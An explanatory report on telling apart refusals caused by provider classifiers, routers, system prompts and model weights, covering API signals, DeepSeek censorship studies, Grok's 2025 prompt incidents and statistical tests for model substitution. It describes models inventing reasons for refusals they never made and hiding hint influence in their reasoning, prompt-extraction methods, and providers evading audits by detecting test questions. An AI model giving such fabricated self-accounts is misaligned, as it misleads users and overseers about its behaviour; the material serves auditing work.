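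### What providers declare

Anthropic's signals are the most detailed. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the developer receives an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually includes one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. Anthropic describes an empty category as a normal and permanent value. If the developer has set up a fallback, the response identifies the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over and which category caused the switch.

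Users of the Claude apps see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*).

OpenAI's API responses also name the model that answered. By October 2025, some ChatGPT replies carried a note that began "Used GPT-5". A user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* quoted an OpenAI help page that calls this note the source of truth about which model handled a message. Another user complained that the mobile app didn't show the note, and that computer users had to hover over a tiny icon to see it.

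Google uses separate codes for blocked prompts and stopped replies. *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for developers, lists reasons such as a term on a blocklist, a suspected jailbreak, or a block by Model Armor, a separate screening service. The page defines the code for a reply that may violate safety policies as meaning that "the model stopped generating", although a note beside it refers to content filters. A developer could easily attribute a filter's action to the model.

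Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* has a similar problem. A blocked prompt returns error 400, while a blocked reply has the finish reason "content_filter". But the message in the sample error for a blocked prompt is "The response was filtered", though no model had responded. Only a separate field shows that the prompt was filtered.

xAI's blocks of requests to its Grok models carry the words "Content violates usage guidelines", as Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia report in *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of 33 systems for detecting harmful content.

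| Signal | Layer it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "refusal" with a category | A classifier | Which text triggered it |
| Anthropic: fallback marker | A classifier and both models | Which text triggered it |
| OpenAI: model name in the response | The model that answered | Why that model answered |
| ChatGPT: "Used GPT-5" note | A router | Which words triggered it |
| OpenAI: "cyber_policy" error | A cybersecurity safeguard | Whether this request or earlier ones caused it |
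| Google: "OTHER" | A block on the prompt, or none for a stopped reply | The reason |
| Microsoft: error 400 or "content_filter" | A filter on the prompt or on the reply | Which words triggered it |
| xAI: "Content violates usage guidelines" | None | Which guideline, and whether the prompt or the reply broke it |

None of these signals shows whether the model would have refused anyway.

### One code with several meanings

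Anthropic has described the "refusal" code in different ways. In 2025, it explained the code as Claude refusing to respond because of safety concerns. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published at the model's launch in June, distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals but says that both appear under this code. According to the guide, the category shows which classifier acted. The newer *Refusals and fallback* presents the code only as the result of a classifier. A developer who reads only the newer page would therefore have no reason to suspect that a "refusal" without a category could have come from the model, as the June guide allows.

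OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can result from a single suspicious request or a history of them. If earlier traffic exceeded a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access to the affected models, and later requests then return the same error. If an app doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, all its users may lose access, so someone asking about train times could get an error caused by a stranger's messages. The "identifier blocked" error is clearer, because OpenAI uses it only after blocking one user of an app.

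The wording of on-screen notices can also affect whether users suspect their past activity. In June 2026, an OpenAI help page listed an older notice, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which directs users' attention to past messages, unlike the newer "This content can't be shown". The page also explained that an account's recent activity could trigger checks on every request, but a July revision, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves that explanation out. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI stopped the practice, but someone who read only the revised page would have no reason to suspect their history.

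A safety flag next to a refusal can also mislead. Developers can ask OpenAI to score a prompt and its reply for harmful content, and OpenAI's *Moderation* warns that a refusal may itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Someone who sees both could then mistake the flag for the cause of the refusal.

Sometimes a filter problem produces what looks like an ordinary refusal. In *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* (April 2026), Xinyu He, a Microsoft employee, described an application that had begun to answer every message, even "hi", with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Nobody had changed the code or the system prompt. A forum moderator, citing internal incident records, wrote that the problem seemed to come from the content filter's settings. But turning off the web search tool had also made the problem go away, and the moderator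 didn't explain the connection.

### Apps, APIs and resellers

The same block can look different depending on how the request reached the model. In the Claude apps, automatic switching is on by default, so someone whose question to Fable triggers the biology classifier usually gets an answer from Opus and a notice. A developer who sends the same question through the API gets an empty response marked "refusal" unless they have set up a fallback. An app built on that API may then show its users its own message that doesn't mention a classifier.

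Fallbacks and classifiers can also differ between Anthropic's own services and cloud resellers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's servers could run the fallback for customers of its own API, but not for those who used the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Those customers had to write the retry into their own software. Anthropic's August 2026 update to the biology safeguards reached its own apps and API first and was due to reach the resellers later. In the meantime, a question about blood tests could have passed the classifier in the app but been blocked at a reseller, under the same model name.

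Anthropic's example of a block before any output records zero output tokens. The example in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* also has an empty reply but records one output token, so a tester who identified blocks by a count of zero would miss it.

A missing marker doesn't rule out a fallback either. At the June launch, if a classifier blocked a streamed reply before any text appeared, the stream began with the fallback model's answer and no marker. Bricken and colleagues describe this retry as invisible, though the final usage record still showed which model had answered. By November the marker appeared in this case too. But after a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may send later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No classifier blocks anything on those turns, so the replies carry no marker, and software that looks only for markers would attribute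 them to the wrong model.

People can also misread an accurate notice. The classifiers for Fable check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news page, and a reader's comment on the page contains attack code. The comment may trigger the cybersecurity classifier, and the user, who sees only their own harmless question, will probably conclude that the classifier misjudged the question.

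A missing notice means different things for different models. Some biology questions trigger a fallback in Opus 5.5 but not in Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The page also says that Anthropic is refining its safeguards to consider "a range of account trust signals", so two people who send the same text may be treated differently.

### Replies without a verdict

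Researchers often have to decide what an empty reply means, and the decision can change their results. Waibl and colleagues asked language models to judge whether texts were harmful, but received no judgement for some texts because the provider's safeguard stopped the model first.

They counted such a block as a verdict of "harmful", since the provider had assessed the content and rejected it. They excluded written refusals, cut-off or unreadable replies and provider errors, because none of these contains a decision. For Claude models, they treated the "refusal" code as a classifier block because Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* attributes the code to classifiers. Their files for the jailbreak tests didn't include stop reasons, so for those tests they counted every empty Claude reply as a block.

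For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this rule produced 3,968 blocks on 21,277 prompts, including 266 on harmless prompts. When Waibl and colleagues excluded the blocks, the model's false-positive rate on the jailbreak tests fell from 14.4% to 3.5%. The same change reduced Sonnet 4.5's rate from 25.6% to 14.2%.

The right figure depends on the question. A company that uses Sonnet 4.6 to screen messages gets the model and Anthropic's classifier together, so it should expect something like the higher rate. Someone who wants to know how well the model itself judges harm needs its verdicts on the blocked prompts, which don't exist. The lower rate leaves those prompts out, and they may also have been the hardest for the model to judge.

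The results also depended on how written refusals were counted. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to judge 4,827 of the prompts. With those refusals excluded, the larger gpt-oss-120b detected 18.5 percentage points more of the jailbreaks than gpt-oss-20b did. Counting the refusals as verdicts of "harmful" reduced the gap to 11.1 points.

### What a model can know about its own reply

If an input filter blocked a request, the model never ran and made no decision to refuse. If an output filter replaced the model's draft, the product discarded that draft. When the user then asks "Why did you refuse?", the model receives the conversation so far, which may contain a stock sentence in place of its own reply. The model was trained to continue such text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation is a reason for refusing. It may therefore invent an ethical objection, even if it never processed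 the original request.

Routing is equally hard for a model to detect, because the product chooses the model before it produces its first token. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But according to OpenAI help text quoted on the company's forum two weeks later, a model's references to itself "can be mistaken or generic". Both can be true if the product usually supplies each model with its name. Users are still better off trusting the note under the reply than the model's own answer.

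After a fallback from Fable, the second model has even less information with which to explain the answer. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, Anthropic passes the text written so far to the fallback model, but not the first model's hidden reasoning. Without streaming, the fallback model doesn't receive the partial answer. If a user asks Opus why the first half of an answer took a certain approach, Opus can only interpret text that another model wrote.

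A developer can tell the model about these events, as Anthropic does with the note in Opus 5's system prompt about users who had selected Fable. The model's account can then be no more accurate than the information it received.

Asking for the model's full reasoning may not help, because Anthropic's classifiers can block requests to repeat it word for word. Someone investigating a refusal this way can therefore get a second one. Ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" don't trigger this block.

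### Experiments on self-explanation

Models are also unreliable when explaining causes inside their own weights and context, where they have the best chance of being right. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The hint was visible to the models, unlike a classifier or a router.

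Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum's approximate size while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

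Models are sometimes right about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into the model's earlier reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it.

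That second test resembles a filter that replaces the model's answer with a stock sentence. The result suggests that a model may occasionally detect that a sentence wasn't its own. But a stock refusal is much less out of place than a random word, so the model would be less likely to identify it as inserted.

In a smaller 2026 experiment, Waibl and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a harmless story about a boy on a bicycle, either in a fresh conversation or just after a summary of a dangerous topic such as atomic weapons. A new copy of the model then read both stories and chose the more threatening one. It picked the story written after the dangerous topic in all ten scenarios, whichever story it read first. If it had guessed once per scenario and kept the same answer in both orders, it would have got all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. When the first topic was bananas, its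 choices were no better than chance.

The model's choices therefore had a cause, but its explanations didn't identify it. The model cited phrases that would fit any cheerful story about cycling. In a related test, the researchers asked the model which of two stories was evaluating it, then asked seven different follow-up questions in separate copies of the same conversation. All seven explanations were confident and coherent, but they conflicted, and each tended to follow the framing of its question. When the researchers challenged the choice, the model justified the opposite one. They present this as exploratory work on a single model, but it suggests that asking for the reason several times, with different wording and in separate copies of a conversation, is a simple check. If the reasons conflict, none of them deserves much trust, and even if they agree, they may all be wrong, because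 a model can repeat the same plausible story.

### Inferring a hidden system prompt

A model has better access to its system prompt than to a filter because the prompt is part of the text it reads, but it may refuse to repeat the prompt. Willison wrote that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy answered yes when asked whether hidden instructions forbade it to show its prompt, and that another mechanism sometimes cut a reply off partway. The yes is some evidence that the prompt caused the refusal, and the interruption suggests that a layer beyond the prompt was also involved.

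A model that recites a prompt could be inventing it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested 11 models whose prompts they knew. They often recovered the true prompt, and they could usually tell a true copy from an invention by checking whether separate attempts agreed. Agreement is good evidence that the replies are based on some stable text, but it can't rule out a decoy, since a company could instruct its model to recite the same false prompt every time.

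An auditor who has a candidate prompt can test whether a product uses it without asking the model to reveal anything. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. The auditor runs the same model with the candidate prompt, sends the same questions to this copy and to the product, and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. The auditor then measures the distance between the two groups' averages.

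To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor mixes the replies together, splits them at random into two new groups and measures again. If b of B random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With 4 such splits out of 999, p is 0.005, so a gap that large would be very unlikely if both groups came from the same setup. Levin and colleagues found that even minor prompt changes could produce detectably different replies.

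A low p-value shows that the two setups differ, but not that the prompt is the cause. A lower temperature, an inserted reminder or an output filter could also change the replies. Someone who copied Anthropic's published prompt into the API and compared the replies with those of the Claude app might well find a difference, since the app adds other text too. A high p-value is even weaker evidence about the prompts, because they may differ only in instructions that the test questions didn't trigger.

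### The bouncer problem

The explanations so far have been incomplete or mistaken, but a provider could also lie. *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who tells a customer he can't come in because of his shoes, when the real reason is one the bouncer would rather not admit. The customer is wearing trainers, so the explanation fits what he can see.

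Suppose a service decides on each request with a rule C(l, d), where l stands for the features it admits to using and d for those it conceals. It rejects a user with features l₀ and d₀, who asks why. The service invents a second rule C′ that uses only l and satisfies

C′(l₀) = C(l₀, d₀)

It then gives the explanation that C′ would support. Such a rule always exists, because it only has to match the real rule in one case. Even "reject everyone with exactly these admitted features" would work. The explanation is consistent with everything the user can observe, so examining that one decision cannot expose it.

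For an AI product, l could be the content of a message and d the history of the account. A provider could block a message because it distrusts the account but tell the user that the content broke its rules. The user might then find a word in the message that could sound dangerous and accept the explanation.

Comparing two decisions can reveal a false explanation that would go undetected from one decision alone. If the same message gets through from one account but not from another, then C(l₀, d₁) and C(l₀, d₂) differ. No rule that uses only the message can produce both results, so an explanation that cites only the message's content is false or at least incomplete. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. The provider can't remove the contradiction by inventing another C′, because it lies in the decisions themselves.

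Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer has little chance of coming across such a pair in practice, because two ordinary users rarely match on every admitted feature and the concealed feature may change only a few decisions. A tester can improve the odds by sending each message from both a trusted and a distrusted account. If the account's history changes the outcome for 2% of messages, the tester needs about 150 different messages for a 95% chance of finding a pair (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who varies the language of the message but always uses the same account will never find one.

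The pairs are harder to interpret in AI products. Answers are sampled, so the tester has to repeat both halves of the pair and compare the rates. The classifier may also have read a saved memory or a file on only one of the accounts, in which case the admitted features didn't match. Even a clean pair shows only that something besides the message mattered. The provider could reply that the two accounts were on different versions of the classifier, and the tester can't choose an account's version or directly check which one it has.

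## What can be learned by comparing two versions of a system?

Comparing two versions of a system can show which layer caused a difference in their answers, provided that the versions differ in only one layer. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to this, since they share a model and differ in their safeguards. The equivalence proof shows that questioning a single sealed product cannot establish which layer is responsible, however many questions the observer asks. A comparison can reveal more because the observer also knows which parts the two versions share.

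Outside observers often know less than they think about how two versions differ. Two services may use the same model name for copies that differ in age or compression. If two layers differ, such as the model and the prompt, a change in the answer shows only that at least one of them matters. Matching replies can also mislead, because a filter may have blocked a request that the model would have refused anyway.

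| Comparison | What it is meant to isolate | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| App and API | The app's prompt and filters | Web search, saved memory, sampling settings, filters on the API |
| Two hosts of one model | One host's filters and serving | Compressed weights, a different version, the other host's filters |
| Weights run locally and the maker's service | Everything the service adds | A smaller local copy, a newer hosted model |
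| Published prompt present and absent | The prompt | Unpublished instructions, live content in the conversation |
| Two models on one service | The model | Filters set differently for each model |

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini's user interface refused questions about political figures more often than other models did, and attributed this to its safety filters. But the interface may also have had its own prompt, and other companies' models have different weights.

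### The same question by two routes

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, came much closer to changing only one layer. The test had 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 of them as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API. Spörer then sent identical requests through NanoGPT, a reseller that forwards them to Moonshot, and Kimi answered all 20.

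If both routes reached the same weights, the weights can't have caused the difference. A filter on Moonshot's direct route is the most likely cause, though the reseller might have altered the requests or used a different kind of account.

The result could also be due to chance, because Spörer retested only questions that had already failed. The 20 refusals were 0.7% of the nearly 3,000 questions, and random failures that rare would almost all disappear on a second attempt by any route. But eight of the refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, and six concerned Nintendo. Random failures would be very unlikely to cluster like this. Sending the 20 questions again by both routes at the same time would show whether chance explains the result.

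A reseller doesn't always remove a filter. Spörer got no refusals from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max through the reseller OpenRouter. Yet *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used OpenRouter and reports that Qwen3-Max returned server errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, which suggests a filter in front of the model. Spörer may have got no refusals because the annual reports contained less that would trigger it.

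### What DeepSeek's service blocks

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs the models in its own app and API, so outsiders can compare all three. Early in 2025, WIRED tested DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, in the company's app, on the hosting service Together AI and on one of WIRED's own computers, according to Fast Feed's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*.

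Larger studies followed. In March 2025, for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asked each version five times, and decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. DeepSeek's site, which was running the company's general model V3, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once.

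Blocks were visible in the traffic, where a normal reply ended with the code "stop" and a blocked one with "content_filter". On screen, a block on the question showed no warning and could look like a refusal by the model. In 62% of DeepSeek's blocks, the service began sending an answer and then withdrew it, often when it was almost complete.

Across the services, blocks on the question were very consistent, but blocks on the answer often varied between attempts. Of 349 queries that drew a block on the answer, only 29 did so in all five attempts. This would be expected from an output filter, since the model's answer to the same question varies. "Who is the leader of China?" was one of the more reliable triggers on DeepSeek's site because almost any correct answer names Xi Jinping.

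DeepSeek's API has a filter as well. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply.

Spörer got the same error when testing different models on the same service. DeepSeek's R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all failed on the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. A shared filter is a simpler explanation than all three models happening to learn the same five exceptions.

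Ablove and colleagues saw blocks on 37% of their queries to DeepSeek's web app, while Qiu and colleagues saw blocks or empty replies on 2% of their queries to its API. This difference doesn't establish that DeepSeek filters the app far more heavily, because the studies used different questions and different models, and the app could also search the web. Excluding questions blocked at the start, the app answered 22% of the time when it had searched the web and 88% when it had not. Search results may have put more sensitive material into the answers, or the service may have searched more often for sensitive questions.

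The choice of questions alone can greatly change such rates. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used Wikipedia articles and reported a rate for DeepSeek of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

### What remains in DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek's own filters can't act on a copy of its R1 model that runs elsewhere, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 still censored its answers when run privately. They gathered about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the rest. Neither kind of reply included the written reasoning that R1 normally produces first.

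The researchers had selected those prompts for being censored, so the set can't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86 categories.

They also tried the original prompts on V3 through Microsoft's cloud service, and V3 censored 13.4% of them. Microsoft has its own filters, but these are very unlikely to produce statements praising Chinese policy. Most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's site also blocked this topic at the question stage, so removing the site's filter might still leave such questions unanswered.

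People who try this comparison at home can easily draw the wrong conclusion. R1 is far too large for a laptop, so they usually run one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's replies. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15–0.30% of the prompts that R1 had censored. Someone who got frank answers from a small model called "DeepSeek-R1" might conclude that all the censorship came from DeepSeek's servers, when the answers differed because the small model has different weights.

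In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues changed only the training data. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus ten questions about Taiwan, each answered with the same refusal sentence. The model then censored 98.5% of new Taiwan questions. A stock refusal can therefore come from the weights after very little training.

Tests by the US government also suggest that the cause is in the weights. NIST (2025), the country's standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the weights locally. On one dataset, V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of English replies and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

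### Two studies that disagree about R1

A later comparison suggests that the censorship comes from DeepSeek's service. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight systems 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. The systems included R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on Amazon's cloud. They measured how much each reply differed in meaning, on average, from the other systems' replies to the same question. A language model also scored the replies for evasiveness and framing.

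By both measures, DeepSeek's own R1 differed clearly from the other systems, but Amazon's copy did not. The two copies were almost indistinguishable on 100 questions about sensitive American topics, so the gap wasn't a general difference in how the hosts handled politics.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that R1 censors most sensitive questions outside DeepSeek's service. The two studies asked different questions, and one measured how far R1's replies were from other models' replies, while the other counted censored answers. Amazon may also have served a different version of R1 or formatted the messages differently. Running one study's questions on the other study's copy of R1 would help explain the discrepancy.

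The distance score can't show whether a deviation comes from the model's weights or from the service around it. As a check, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of DeepSeek's and Claude's answers, so the deviation was entirely in the weights. The model's score rose with DeepSeek's share of the answers.

A comparison of Meta's AI chatbot with the open version of Llama 4 used 50 questions about Meta. Only the chatbot deviated significantly. Its system prompt, a filter or further training could each have caused the deviation.

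Taken together, the DeepSeek studies support some attributions much better than others:

| Behaviour | Where researchers saw it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| "Content Exists Risk" error | DeepSeek's API | Service |
| Answer withdrawn partway, with a filter code | DeepSeek's site | Service |
| Stock pro-China statement with no reasoning | R1 run privately, V3 on Microsoft's cloud | Weights |
| Short refusal with no error code | R1 run privately, V3 on Microsoft's cloud | Weights |
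| Reasoning on the topic, answer that drops it | DeepSeek's API | Unclear |

The last row comes from Qiu and colleagues. For 72 of their topics, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. To find out what the answer should have contained, they gave R1's reasoning to V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's. Switching to V3 changed both the weights and any hidden step between reasoning and answer, so either could have caused a mismatch.

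### When researchers can test only the hosted version

Many studies test models only through hosted services. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The benchmark suggests censorship by the provider as a possible explanation, but training the model to avoid the subject could produce the same drop. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) limits its conclusions to deployed behaviour because API providers may add instructions or filters that customers can't see.

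*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that censorship in the service applies only to that service, while censorship in the weights is present in every copy of the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1 as having both, and notes that the boundary between them is much harder to find when a company keeps its weights private.

Even open weights don't fully show what caused an answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) measured 74% censorship in the open model Qwen3-8B on a set of adversarial prompts. Several Qwen models on the API returned too many errors to test, which is consistent with an added filter. The study also found that open Chinese models gave slanted answers more often than they refused, so counting only refusals would miss most of the effect.

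Researchers with the weights can also compare a model before and after its final stages of training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained an early Qwen2.5 model to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but failed on China-sensitive ones. This suggests that the later training introduced the sensitivity, though not that this was deliberate.

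### Grok's prompts in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, as well as in private chats. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

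The ideal test would have run the same model with the normal prompt and with the altered one. Outsiders could use the published prompts as the normal version, but xAI did not disclose how the change had been made, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok gave users a version of the instruction, which was to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. A developer could add that instruction to a prompt and see whether Grok behaved the same way. If it did, such an instruction would be enough to cause the behaviour, but Grok could still have made up the wording it gave users.

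A second incident that month was even harder to trace. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt was responsible.

By July, outsiders could read Grok's published prompt and follow its changes. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a fact-checking article published two days later, pointed to the new instruction. It concluded that two things had probably contributed, Grok's training, including how the model was told to respond, and the material it drew on.

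xAI then gave a more specific explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update made Grok draw on existing X posts even when they contained extremist views, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It was active for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. the next day.

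The outside diagnosis was right that instructions and source material mattered, but outsiders couldn't identify the code change from the published prompt alone. The new prompt line had been in place for at least a day before the code changed, so they could check public replies from that period to see whether the line alone produced similar posts. They could also compare the public posts with private chats, which stayed open after xAI froze the account, though those chats may have used different instructions.

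An exact reproduction wasn't possible because it would have needed the old code, the same model and the X posts that Grok had read. xAI has since removed the code and published a new prompt, so a calm reply from the new system can't show which part of the old system caused the problem.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is a reasonable description of what had changed. But another model might have ignored the extremist posts, so it doesn't follow that Grok's training played no part.

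### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A few striking replies can reveal a change as large as Grok's, but subtler differences need statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the standard method. An auditor has a reference, such as open weights on a trusted computer, and an endpoint that is supposed to serve the same model. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same for the endpoint. The test compares two hypotheses:

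H₀: P = Q on the auditor's prompts

H₁: P ≠ Q on at least one of them

The auditor collects replies from both and checks whether replies from different sources resemble each other less than replies from the same source. A function k(y, y′), called a kernel, measures how similar two replies are. If y and y′ are independent replies from P, and z and z′ are independent replies from Q, the maximum mean discrepancy for a prompt is

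MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over many draws. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the endpoint answers "yes" 70% and "no" 30%. Let k be 1 when two replies match and 0 when they don't. Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two endpoint replies match with probability 0.58, and a reference reply matches an endpoint reply with probability 0.66. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

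Long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. This kernel can miss some differences however large the sample, but it needs far fewer replies to detect the common ones. To judge whether a discrepancy is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the two sets of replies together, as in the test for a hidden system prompt.

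In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration in about 77% of trials (its median power), with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save money. The test detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It usually detected a short round of extra training, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

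In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with two references, the full-precision weights and a common half-precision version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

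Some of the gaps were large. On Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed, so a pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### Cheaper models and honest differences

A provider can profit from substituting models by charging for a large one and running a small one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also describes less dishonest reasons, such as moving requests to another version when the intended one is overloaded. A provider that wants to avoid detection could recognize test questions and answer them with the intended model, or substitute the cheaper model on only some requests.

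Partial substitution is difficult to detect with the method above. If a share ρ of replies comes from another model R, the endpoint's distribution is Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR, and

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R)

With 10% substitution, the discrepancy is only 1% of what it would be if the provider had replaced the model entirely.

Honest hosts also differ because they use different chips, software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint falls outside a range of legitimate configurations, and looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. Other tests that allowed for the same configurations had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests. *API-TAIL*'s method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints never exceeded 6.9%.

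Even at those rates, a broad search can flag more honest endpoints than dishonest ones. Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, two of which substitute models, with 69% power and the highest false-alarm rate of 6.9%. The auditor would expect to flag about seven honest endpoints and only one or two dishonest ones. A single failed test is therefore a reason to test again before accusing a reseller.

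*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, which draws one reply from the endpoint and about 100 from a trusted copy. It scores each reply by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens. If both serve the same model, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere when the replies are ordered by score. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the tools a model chooses rather than to the words it writes.

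### Detecting small changes over time

An auditor can also compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior, which requires no trusted copy. Detecting a small change from sampled replies takes many samples. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 49%, the auditor needs about 39,000 samples from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Some APIs return each token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. In that example, the log-probability falls from −0.693 to −0.713. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of the same rounding that affects replies at temperature zero. If that variation had a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 requests from each period would be enough to detect the fall.

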